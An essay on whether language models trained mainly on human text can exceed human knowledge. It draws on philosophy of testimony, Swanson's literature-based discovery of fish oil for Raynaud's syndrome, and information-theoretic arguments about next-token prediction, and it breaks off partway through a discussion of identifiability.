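# Whether models trained only on human testimony can exceed human knowledge, and what that changes for alignment

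## What it means to learn only from what people have said

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing a very large amount of it. In the first stage of training, nearly all of that text comes from people, who wrote it as books, articles, web pages, forum posts and computer code. Philosophers call this kind of source testimony, a term that covers more than the statements of witnesses in court. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* defines it as one person telling something to someone else. A person who sees a chair across the room relies on perception, one who remembers breakfast relies on memory, and one who believes the bakery is closed because a friend said so relies on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that much of what anyone knows about history,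 science and politics comes from testimony.

People can usually supplement what they hear by looking for themselves. Someone who doubts what a friend says about a bakery can walk there and check. A language model in its first stage of training can't do this, which raises the questions of whether a learner confined to human testimony can come to know anything that no human knew, and what changes when the learner can also act and observe the results.

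*Large Language Epistemology*, an essay on whether language models know anything, compares a model to a person who has spent their whole life on a spaceship, with an excellent memory and a huge library of text, audio and video about the forests of Earth. The essay expects this person to be highly reliable on whatever the library states directly, but to reach odd conclusions when inferring beyond it. Most readers will probably agree about the reliability. Whether the inferences would be odd is in dispute, and the analogy cannot settle it, because a careful reader of a large library might also notice patterns that none of its writers noticed.

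### How language models learn

The first stage of training is pretraining. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as follows. The model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The text comes in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the ones before it:

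P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, so after "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives the highest probability to "be". An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. It repeats this across text that often runs to trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, so if people often write a falsehood in a particular context, the model lowers its error by predicting that falsehood there.

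Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what demonstrators did or wrote. A driving program that learns from recordings of human drivers is another example. Developers use imitation again when they turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further on selected examples of requests and good replies. They then usually adjust the model using human rankings of its answers. In this last stage the model is no longer copying text, but human opinion is still the standard it has to meet.

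Reinforcement learning trains a model on the outcomes of its actions. Each outcome is scored, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. The score can come from people or from an automatic check, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs or a set of tests that software must pass. An automatic check can approve an answer that no person had thought of.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn from examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", whereas a learner from experience does something and sees what follows. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that a system could hardly predict trillions of tokens of human text without building a model of the world. Sutton replied that such a system can predict what a person would say, which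 is different from predicting what will happen. They agreed that learning from experience is powerful, but disagreed about how much a system can learn about the world by predicting what people say.

Tool use is separate from training. A model with tools can write a search query, a calculation or a whole program, which other software runs, and the result comes back as new text for the model to read. The model's weights may not change, but it now has information that was in nobody's testimony when its training ended, such as the output of a program that nobody had run before.

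### Three senses of "exceed"

The claim that a model exceeds human knowledge can mean at least three things, some of which would be much more surprising than others. Suppose a patient takes two medicines and has begun to faint.

*Exceeding the individuals* means doing better than every person who contributed to the training text. Suppose that three doctors each diagnose patients correctly 80 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Their majority verdict is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). A model that learned from the notes of all three could match the majority, and so beat each doctor, without containing any medical fact that the doctors lacked. A model can also exceed individuals in breadth. A heart specialist may know little about nerves, so a model that had absorbed both specialities would cover more than either specialist.

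*Exceeding the explicit record* means knowing something that follows from what people have written but that nobody has stated. The record is all the human text available for training. Suppose a patient who takes two medicines faints. One paper reports that the first medicine blocks a certain enzyme. An unconnected paper, in a journal with different readers, reports that the same enzyme clears the second medicine from the blood. Together they imply that the second medicine will build up in anyone who takes both, which could explain the fainting, but no doctor has made the connection.

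Human institutions already produce knowledge of roughly this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen about the United Nations Population Commission, a 47-member body that published a report on population trends in 2002. One claim in the report combines a rise in North America, no change in Central America and a decline in South America. As philosophers discuss the case, different members had worked on different regions without sharing their findings. None of them believed the combined claim, or had evidence for all of it, until the report came out.

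*Exceeding what the record supports* means knowing something that the record leaves undetermined. Suppose that the second medicine damages the heart after ten years of use, that it has been on sale for three, and that nothing known about its chemistry hints at the danger. The papers, patient notes and tables produced so far would be the same whether the medicine was safe or harmful, so no method of reading them could show which it is. Someone has to wait and observe patients, or run an experiment that brings the damage on sooner. A model could name the right side effect by luck, particularly if it listed a hundred candidates, but it would not know that the medicine causes it.

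The boundary between the second and third senses is less clear than the examples suggest, because the record may make a conclusion likely without making it certain. The inference about the enzyme could be wrong, since the body may have another way of clearing the medicine, and only a measurement in patients would settle the question. Conversely, if the medicine resembled an older one known to harm the heart, a good reader could warn of the danger before anyone fell ill.

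A new mathematical proof can exceed the explicit record without any new observation, because a theorem follows from axioms and definitions already on the record, however hard the proof is to find. Sutton drew a similar distinction when Patel said to him that language models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from making a model of the physical world, which "has to be learned". The distinction is useful even to readers who don't share his wider pessimism about language models. It implies that even many impressive new theorems would leave open whether a model can learn new facts about medicines from text alone.

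### What the record holds besides testimony

Besides things people say, the record contains tables of temperatures, laboratory measurements, scores of games, error messages, the output of programs and reports of experiments. Nobody asserted most of these entries in any ordinary sense; an automatic weather station, for example, may have written a million lines that no one has ever read.

Whether such material counts as testimony depends on the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady requires a speaker with the relevant competence to offer a statement as evidence on an unresolved question to people who need that evidence. A thermometer's log does not qualify. Under Jennifer Lackey's broader account, something can be testimony for a hearer who reasonably takes an act of communication to convey the information, whatever the speaker intended.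 A published table of measurements could qualify, since publishing it is an act of communication, but it would still contain more information than the person who published it had taken in.

Millière and Buckner note that a language model's ability to produce plausible chess moves is not very mysterious if its training data contain thousands of game transcripts. A transcript is testimony about which moves the players made, but it is also a sample of skilled play, from which a learner might pick up regularities that neither player could have put into words. If the players were chess programs stronger than any human, the transcript would show an ability that no person has, even if a person typed it in. Similarly, a hospital's table of blood tests may show the two medicines building up in the blood of patients who took both, even if the doctor who compiled the table was studying something else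 and never looked for this.

The record also leaves out a great deal. People choose what to measure and what to publish, and *Large Language Epistemology* adds that writers omit the setting in which they wrote because their first readers already knew it. The essay's example is a sentence with seven meanings, depending on which word the speaker stresses, and the stress is lost when the sentence is written down.

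Learning only from testimony is an ideal case, roughly like a frictionless surface in physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends studying pure cases of human belief, even though beliefs often rest on testimony and perception together, because understanding the pure cases should help with the mixed ones. A text-only model, which learns solely by predicting human-made text, is already a mixed case. It learns from what people believed and also from traces of the world that people passed on without anyone forming a belief about them. If such a model turned out to know something new, we would want to know which of these two sources the knowledge came from.

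### Why current models do not settle the question

Today's leading models learn from an even wider mix of sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, lists information from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, so even the text was not purely human. The model then went through "substantial post-training", meaning further training after the pretraining stage. Google (2026), in a summary of the training data for its Gemini models, lists images, audio and video alongside web documents and code, and then reinforcement learning data and human preferences for the later stage. OpenAI's models went through a similar sequence. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, learn to reason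 through reinforcement learning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that since January 2025, improvements in AI capabilities have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra computing power at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and from more data and computing power in the initial training.

A striking result from a current model is therefore weak evidence about text-only models. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it reported that the model had carried out new genomics research over more than a week of largely autonomous work. Mythos 5 gathered data on millions of single cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a separate machine learning model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. That model outperformed one a hundred times larger that had recently been published in *Science*.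 Pretraining on text presumably gave Mythos 5 its knowledge of biology and programming, and post-training may have taught it to persist with a long task. The cell data, however, were measurements, and the new model found patterns in them through computation that Mythos 5 ran with tools. The case is good evidence of what all of these can do together, but it doesn't show how far pretraining on text would have gone by itself.

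Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because pretraining rewards next-token prediction, a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. This inference ignores later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. A text-only model might acquire abilities that nobody aimed for. To find out, researchers have to compare base models, or small models whose training data they control completely, with models that also learned from outcomes.

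### The stake for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. If a model only copies people, its abilities and conduct may stay within a range that people know and can judge. That range includes fraud and cruelty, so imitation does not guarantee good behaviour, but these dangers are familiar, and some researchers have built formal safety arguments on staying close to what a human would do. Each sense of exceeding human knowledge strains this limit in a different way. If a model beats every individual doctor, it may be right when the doctor checking its diagnosis is wrong, though a panel of specialists could still catch its errors. If it infers an unknown drug interaction from two papers, a reviewer can read them and follow the reasoning. If it discovers a side effect through its own experiments, the reviewer has to repeat the experiments or accept the result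 unchecked. Reinforcement learning also moves models away from human conduct more directly, since it strengthens whatever scores well, including methods that no person would have used.

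## Philosophical arguments: whether testimony can give a hearer knowledge that no speaker had

Philosophers have traditionally held that testimony passes knowledge on but never creates it, a position called the transmission view. Defenders of the generation view argue that testimony can give a hearer knowledge that the speaker lacked. If the transmission view were right about every way of learning from text, a model trained only on text could at best collect what people already knew.

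### Two theses about transmission

Graham and Bachman's *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (2019) splits the transmission view into two theses. Let p stand for any statement, such as "the bakery is closed".

*Necessity*: a hearer who believes p on a speaker's word can come to know p only if the speaker knows p.

*Sufficiency* is the thesis that if a speaker knows p, and a hearer believes p on the speaker's word with no reason to doubt it, then the hearer also comes to know p.

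According to the necessity thesis, a hearer can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has it. Graham and Bachman compare this to help with a bar bill, since a friend with money can pay for someone who has none, but a friend who is just as broke can't. Robert Audi put the thesis this way: "Testimony transmits knowledge but does not, as such, generate it." Michael Welbourne agreed that the speaker must have knowledge to communicate, and Michael Dummett required it of whoever first passed the information on. Tyler Burge's early work supports the sufficiency thesis, that people who take a belief from others in the normal way acquire knowledge if the others have it.

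Much of the view's appeal comes from an analogy with memory. Nobody can know by memory today that the bakery closed in March unless they knew it earlier. Dummett thought that testimony works the same way between two people, preserving knowledge without adding any. If the analogy holds, testimony is what Alvin Plantinga called "a second-class citizen of the epistemic republic" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), because it spreads knowledge within a community without adding to what the community as a whole knows. Critics dispute the analogy, and Jennifer Lackey argues that even memory can generate knowledge.

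The sufficiency thesis probably fails as it stands. In one of Lackey's cases, a visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. She knows the way and tells him, but he picked her by luck, and everyone else in that part of town is a liar or incompetent. In another, a man is so infatuated with his friend that he would believe anything the friend said, whatever the evidence against it, and this time the friend is telling the truth. Lackey concludes that neither hearer gains knowledge, although both speakers have it. A model that absorbed every sentence without weighing it would be in a similar position, so it could fall short of its sources as well as exceed them. Graham and Bachman add that if a hearer needs something besides the speaker's knowledge, that something might be enough on its own.

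### Teachers who do not believe their lessons

Lackey's best-known case against necessity, quoted in full in Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission*, concerns Stella, a schoolteacher and devout creationist. She accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports. After reading reliable books, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, and most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it, so she doesn't know it. Her pupils believe her, and they seem to come to know it.

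Paul Faulkner replied that somebody earlier in the chain knew. The biologists behind Stella's books had the knowledge, and the children got it through Stella even though she lacked it herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the revised thesis that a hearer gains testimonial knowledge of p only if the first speaker in the chain knows p in some non-testimonial way. This version matters more for language models than the original does, because a model learns from text that has passed through many people, and whether the last writer believed what they wrote makes little difference. But if the first speaker always has to know, no model could learn by testimony a fact that no human ever knew.

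Peter Graham designed a case to get round the revision. Mr Jones, another creationist, teaches evolution because his school requires it, and he has come to understand fossils well. On a field trip he finds one, works out what the theory implies about it, and tells the children that an extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. He doesn't believe this himself, because he doesn't think the Earth is that old. Nobody else has seen the fossil, so if the children now know about the creature, they are the first to know.

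Carter and Nickel thought a critic could dismiss Mr Jones because he isn't a practising scientist. They also saw a problem with a variant in which a creationist researcher digs up proof of human evolution, since the teacher could have learned the same conclusion from any textbook. Their own case therefore uses a new discovery and real experts. Three eminent physicists hold a religious doctrine that the existence of a certain particle would undermine. A religious foundation funds them generously and unconditionally, and they expect to show that the particle doesn't appear. One of them observes it and submits a paper to *Nature*. The other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm the result, but none of the three believes it. Stella teaches the finding in an optional physics class, and her students come to know that the particle exists, though nobody before them in the chain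 of testimony knew it.

Burge had defended the requirement that the first speaker know, but such cases led him to give it up in 2013. He now holds that the knowledge resides in the chain collectively. In Mr Jones's case, other people know what fossils of that kind show, Mr Jones knows what he has found, and together these support what the children learn. Burge points out that mathematical proofs and scientific explanations often work like this, with no individual in full control of the whole. Carter and Nickel worry that his answer is dogmatic. A scientific instrument that displays its readings in plain English can give its user knowledge, and no one insists that the instrument must know anything. They ask why human testimony should be different.

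This dispute matters less for a learner from text than it might seem, because both sides agree that the children end up knowing something that no individual knew before. They disagree about whether the pieces already amounted to knowledge while they were scattered along the chain. The United Nations population report raises the same question, since no member of the commission had believed its combined claim.

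Audi raises a different objection to the teacher cases. If the pupils rely entirely on the teacher's word, they don't gain knowledge, because the teacher would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If they also have reason to think the school teaches only truths, they may gain knowledge, but not purely from testimony. Carter and Nickel answer that Stella's physics class is optional and nobody makes her teach the new result. They add that if a background belief that the school is reliable stopped the pupils' knowledge from being testimonial, hardly anything learned in a classroom would count as testimonial, which is absurd. This seems right, and Audi's charge of unreliability is even harder to press against the physicists, who published a result they had expected not to find.

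### What remains of the necessity thesis

Defenders have proposed weaker versions of necessity. Some require only that the speaker be in a position to know p, as Stella is. Stephen Wright requires that the speaker have a good justification for p, whether or not she believes it. Burge requires supporting knowledge somewhere in the chain of testimony. The teachers and the physicists meet all these conditions, because in each case somebody had the evidence and only the belief was missing.

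Lackey imagines Bertha, whose brain lesions make her consistently mistake one animal for another and just as consistently lie about what she thinks she saw. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says she saw a deer. Lackey holds that Henry, who believes her, can know that there was a deer, because Bertha's statements are reliable even though her beliefs are not. Many people will doubt that anyone can learn from such a speaker. If Lackey is right, though, a person can pass on accurate information without ever believing it, much as a record of chess moves may contain regularities that the player never noticed.

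Charlie Pelling's case of a territorial farmer goes further, because the speaker has no good evidence at all. Farmer Fred hears a rustle in the bushes, assumes it is Randy, and shouts that Randy is trespassing. Many animals live nearby, so Fred is right only by luck. Pelling argues that Randy still learns that he is trespassing, because he could not easily have come to believe this from somebody's words unless he really was on Fred's land. Randy's knowledge therefore depends on where he is standing. Somebody who read a transcript of the shout a year later would have only Fred's lucky guess. A text-only model is in the same position as that reader, so the case offers little support for the idea that such a model could gain knowledge its sources lacked.

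Lackey and Graham concluded that whether a hearer gains knowledge depends on the reliability of the channel rather than the speaker's state of mind. Lackey locates this reliability in the speaker's statement, and Graham in the hearer's understanding of it. So even on the generation view, hearers can gain knowledge from words only if something connects those words to the facts.

In *What is Transmission?*, Greco (2015) gives the transmission view a more modest role by distinguishing between bringing information into a community and distributing it once it is there. A mother who tells her son that there is milk in the fridge is distributing information, and he can simply believe her. A murder suspect who tells a detective that he was elsewhere is offering new information, which the detective has to check. Greco counts only successful distribution as transmission, and only transmission requires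 the speaker to know. He can therefore keep what is attractive in the transmission view while accepting that people also learn from testimony in other ways. His distinction also suggests a difficulty for a learner trained on the whole record of human testimony, which mixes both kinds, often with nothing to tell them apart.

### Being told something and working it out

In all these cases the hearer ends up believing the statement that the speaker made, or seemed to make. A reader can also take the fact that various people said various things as evidence for a conclusion that none of them stated. Defenders of the transmission view have always allowed something like this, though they don't call the result testimonial knowledge. As Graham and Bachman explain, they accept that a hearer may treat a person's statements as signs, as one might predict the weather from an animal's behaviour, and that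 what the speaker knows then doesn't matter. So even if the necessity thesis were true, it would limit only what someone can learn by taking another person's word, not what they can infer from what people say.

One of Graham's cases lies between the two. Susan sees a woman knock over a statue in a library and tells Bill on the phone that Judy did it. She is right, but she has never heard of Judy's twin, Trudy, who is also working nearby, and would have mistaken her for Judy. Bill was looking at Trudy when he heard the crash. Graham argues that Bill knows it was Judy, although Susan doesn't, because only Bill can rule out that it was Trudy. In a library of texts, a second document could provide the evidence that Bill got by seeing Trudy.

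A hearer can seem justified in believing what two speakers agree on, even when the speakers' evidence conflicts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Leonard describes two detectives investigating the theft of a curry from a restaurant. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief, and you seem justified in believing it. Leonard uses the case to argue against the idea that a hearer's belief rests on whatever evidence the speaker had. If you had taken on both detectives' evidence, you would have a strong case against Steph and a strong case against Seth, which together give poor support to the claim that there was only one thief.

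Suppose someone reads both detectives' files. This reader can work out that at least one detective is wrong, which neither has said and, if they have never compared notes, neither believes. The reader also has more reason than you to doubt that there was a single thief. A learner that takes in more of the record may therefore gain beliefs that its sources lack and lose beliefs that they share.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

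Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, showed that such inferences can lead to real medical hypotheses. In the 1980s he coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that published work implies but nobody has drawn. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) quotes his description of the scientific literature as "a vast mosaic of undiscovered connections". Swanson looked for pairs of research fields that were "complementary but disjoint", meaning that their findings fitted together but their researchers were unaware of one another.

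His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers go into spasm in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a tool for finding such links, describes his steps. Swanson searched the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched for work on these properties of blood in articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and found reports that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. From these two sets of findings, he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

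*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial of the idea. Researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which. The researchers chilled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, benefited. At the start, the researchers could provoke an attack in eleven of these patients on fish oil and nine on olive oil. At a later visit, they could no longer do so in five of the eleven and one of the nine.

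These numbers are small, and the difference between five of eleven and one of nine only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial's abstract does not mention Swanson. It gives a separate reason for trying fish oil, which is that these fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond when the blood supply is low. The result supports Swanson's hypothesis but does not show that he prompted the research, and the researchers may well have reached the idea another way.

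Before the trial, Swanson seems to have known only that the published findings gave a good reason to expect fish oil to help, not that it does. Fish oil might have thinned patients' blood too little to matter, or thick blood might have been a side effect of the disease rather than a cause of the attacks. Bekhuis accordingly says that such links still need independent experiments. The difference between primary and secondary Raynaud's shows the need for experiments more clearly, because nothing in Swanson's two-step argument gave a reason to expect it, and researchers had to chill patients' hands to find it.

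A machine that infers connections from the literature must also choose among them, since one that listed every possible connection would hardly deserve credit for discovering the true ones. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues work on literature-based discovery, the field that grew out of Swanson's work. They describe its basic pattern as inferring that perhaps A affects C when one article reports that A affects B and another that B affects C, and they call the number of such links in the literature astronomical. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* gives two examples. When its program ranked possible connections by the number of intermediate topics they shared, fish oil came 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's, and magnesium, which Swanson had proposed as a treatment for migraine, came 166th on the list for that condition. Counting shared topics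 is a crude way to read, and Swanson did not work by ranking everything, so a better reader might have placed both much higher.

Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses that a handful of research groups have published using such methods, and experiments have confirmed some of them. They also describe a trade-off in which more surprising hypotheses are, other things being equal, less likely to be true. For example, the suggestion that a steroid will work because a similar one does is likely to be right but unlikely to interest anyone. A learner therefore needs some way to tell which surprising hypotheses are likely to be true if it is to go far beyond the explicit record.

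### Checking sources without leaving the library

Doctors can test Swanson's idea on patients, but a text-only learner has only its sources to help it decide how far to trust them. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could be justified in believing testimony on those terms. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on testimony. On this view, I can believe my friend about her new puppy because I have seen that she is usually right about such things. Trust in testimony then reduces to perception, memory and inference. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. Reid observed that children trust others long before they have any evidence that others are trustworthy.

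C. A. J. Coady accused Hume's followers of circularity. To check what Alice says, I may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill, I may have to ask Carly. Either I eventually come back to Alice or I keep asking forever. Coady added that nobody has time to confirm more than a small part of what they have heard about history or medicine.

James Van Cleve replied that he had checked plenty of testimony himself. He had seen the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal, and thousands of times he had found beer in a fridge or a toilet down the hall where someone had told him to look. He argued that what matters is the number of successful checks, even if they cover few of his beliefs. Tomoji Shogenji replied that testimony gains a little support whenever an observation matches an expectation based partly on what people told us. Both answers are reasonable for humans, but they depend on the hearer's own observations,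 and a text-only learner can't check what it reads against the world. Such a learner can't escape Coady's circle, so a strict reductionist should conclude that it isn't justified in believing anything it reads.

Non-reductionists can grant knowledge more readily, but their view faces an objection. Lackey asks us to imagine finding a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, which describes tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. We have no particular reason to doubt or believe it, and Lackey thinks that believing it would be irresponsible. A text-only learner is in roughly the same position with all of its training text. One way out draws on Sanford Goldberg's argument that young children can know what they hear partly because their caretakers shield them from falsehoods. People who select a model's training text might do something similar, in which case the checking would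 happen outside the learner.

Comparing texts with one another can partly replace a check. If two texts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and if independent sources agree, that is some evidence that they are right. If an almanac forecasts an eclipse and a hundred diarists who never saw the almanac describe darkness at noon on that day, the simplest explanation is that there was an eclipse. But a learner confined to text has to work out from more text whether its sources are independent, and it can get this wrong. In another of Graham's cases, the army of a small country plans a coup and forces every reporter but one to write that the president is dead, whatever happens. The president does die and all the papers agree, but nearly all of them would have reported his death even if he had lived.

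Coady argued that testimony as a whole could not be mostly false, because nobody could interpret a language without assuming that its speakers usually say true things. To understand Martians, for example, we would have to match their words to the things around them. A learner trained only on text can't do this matching. Graham also rejected the argument itself. He imagined people who are honest and understand one another perfectly, but whose faulty perception or memory gives them mostly false beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings. Their library could still be consistent, and a learner that became very good at predicting its next sentence would have learned their errors.

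Reported measurements give a learner better grounds for knowledge. A weather station records its readings without any intent to deceive, and if the logs of thousands of stations fit together as the physics of weather implies, a shared mistake or a hoax is unlikely. But the learner still relies on people for what the numbers refer to, where the instruments stood and whether they worked. Alvin Goldman gives the example of a box of thermometers, all but one of which are broken and always read 98°F. Someone happens to take out the working one when it also reads 98°F. Goldman thinks this person doesn't know the temperature. They could warm the thermometer to see whether the reading changes, but a learner with only the written figure has to hope that someone else did so and recorded the result.

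A learner that cannot check its sources may still be right. On Lackey's and Graham's accounts, reliability can support knowledge even when the hearer has no independent proof of it. If a model has no beliefs, then it knows nothing on the usual definition, but its medical answers could still be true far more often than any doctor's, and that would presumably matter more to patients. The learner cannot find out for itself, however, which of its sources or conclusions are wrong when the rest of the testimony doesn't reveal the error.

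### How far the arguments reach

Even the strictest transmission view lets a learner know more than any one speaker, because a hearer can collect what each of a thousand speakers knows. To be more accurate than the speakers, the learner has to weigh their reports against one another, for instance by pooling them statistically. This is inference, which the transmission view does not restrict. Inference also lets a learner go beyond the explicit record, as Swanson did when he found an argument for fish oil that nobody had put together. In these cases, the dispute over whether a speaker must first know what the hearer learns is mostly about which conclusions count as testimonial knowledge.

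None of these arguments shows that a learner can exceed what the record supports. In each case, someone was in contact with the facts: the physicists had seen the particle, Mr Jones had the fossil in his hand, Bertha's eyes responded to the deer, whatever she believed about it, and Randy was standing on Fred's land. Without that contact, the hearer would have at best a lucky guess. These thought experiments can't show how much the human record settles, or whether a real learner would find it there.

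## Theoretical arguments: what human text reveals to an ideal predictor, and what it leaves open

One way to ask how much the human record reveals is to imagine an ideal predictor, a system that predicts human text as well as the text allows. A real model trained only on text can at best match it and may do much worse.

### What pretraining rewards

Developers score a model's predictions with a quantity called cross-entropy. Write Q(x | c) for the probability that human text continues with token x after context c, and P(x | c) for the probability that the model gives to that token. The model's loss is the average of −log P(x | c) over human text, and it splits into two parts:

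loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the text, the part of its unpredictability that no model can remove. D(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when P equals Q, so the loss is lowest at the true conditional distribution of the text, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes. The formula has no term for the ability of the people who wrote the text.

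Suppose that 90 per cent of people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 10 per cent with "Sydney". A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.47 bits. A model that gives Canberra 99 per cent and Sydney 1 per cent is closer to the truth about Australia, but its loss is 0.68 bits. To minimise its loss from this phrase alone, a model has to give the mistake a probability equal to how often people make it. It can reduce its loss further by using the rest of the page to infer who is writing, since the error is less likely in an atlas than in a child's homework.

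### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, used this objective to argue that training on human text doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. A person can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor 8633 to predict what follows. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer factor the result in a practical time.

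Ordinary text contains similar asymmetries. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that names the murderer near the end. The author may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to solve the crime. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars for years without discovering the laws of planetary motion. A model that had to predict each entry in his journal would lower its loss by discovering them.

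These examples refute the argument that a model can't predict text better by becoming more capable than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky also wrote that the models' task is harder than being a human, though his argument against a human-level limit doesn't depend on that comparison. Commenters objected that "being a human" has no fixed level of difficulty, since people also face tasks that nobody does perfectly.

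The argument needs a further step before it applies to real models, because rewarding a model for solving a problem doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution. Yudkowsky himself expected language models to fail at factoring large numbers. The supplement likewise treats whether current training methods are adequate as a separate question, and mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

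Finzi and colleagues tested the step directly. They took random strings of 32 bits, applied a simple rule four times to each, and hid some of the original bits. A language model saw the remaining bits and had to predict the result. Generating the data took only a few simple operations, but the computing power needed to learn the prediction grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as if the model had to try every possibility. In an easier experiment, a table gave the probability that each of eight symbols would follow another, and the researchers hid part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence it was reading, although the program that generated the sequence never did any such estimation. Training can therefore produce an ability the source lacked, provided the model can learn it with a feasible amount of computation.

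Cost matters in ordinary pretraining too. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a standard formula for how loss falls with computing power C:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Halving the distance to the 1.7 floor takes about 90 times as much computing power. An ability that helps with one token in a billion barely changes the average, so a model could come close to the floor without acquiring that ability, even if it would be very valuable to scientists. Gundlach and colleagues expect models to converge as they approach the distribution of human text, but say reinforcement learning and synthetic data could change this.

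### Combining many unreliable reports

A predictor can also exceed the individuals by combining what they wrote. Suppose that 100 people independently report whether a medicine causes dizziness, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, whatever the true answer. Sixty say yes and forty say no. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each no divides them by the same amount. A reader who began with even odds should end with

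1.5⁶⁰ / 1.5⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 to 1

in favour of yes. The reader can be 99.97 per cent sure, although no reporter was better than 60 per cent reliable.

Now suppose that all 100 people say yes, but all are repeating one source that is right 60 per cent of the time. The odds that they are right are only 1.5 to 1. A reader who mistook the reports for independent would calculate odds of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, and would be wrong in 40 per cent of cases.

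*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports pooling many people's judgments by citing Francis Galton's report of a 1906 weight-judging competition. The median of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Combining the guesses cancelled out much of the random error. A commenter replied that human errors might be mostly shared bias, which averaging would not remove. The written record surely contains both kinds of error, so the benefit of pooling should vary a lot between topics, and controlled experiments can measure it.

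The training objective also rewards pooling only where the true answer affects later text. To predict a 101st report of the same kind, a model needs only the rate at which people say yes, about 60 per cent. But if the results of a large trial follow the 100 reports, a model that has inferred the true answer will predict those results better.

### Two worlds that would produce the same text

The odds of 3,300 to 1 depended on knowing how reliable the reporters were. If the reader doesn't know this, two explanations could fit the reports equally well. The medicine might cause dizziness, with each person right 60 per cent of the time. Or it might not cause dizziness, but a common misconception makes each person right only 40 per cent of the time. Either way, each person says yes with a probability of 60 per cent, so a million more reports would not help the reader choose between the two explanations.

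Statisticians say that the answer is not identifiable from such data. For any two worlds A and B, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of A over B after reading = odds before reading × P(text | A) / P(text | B)

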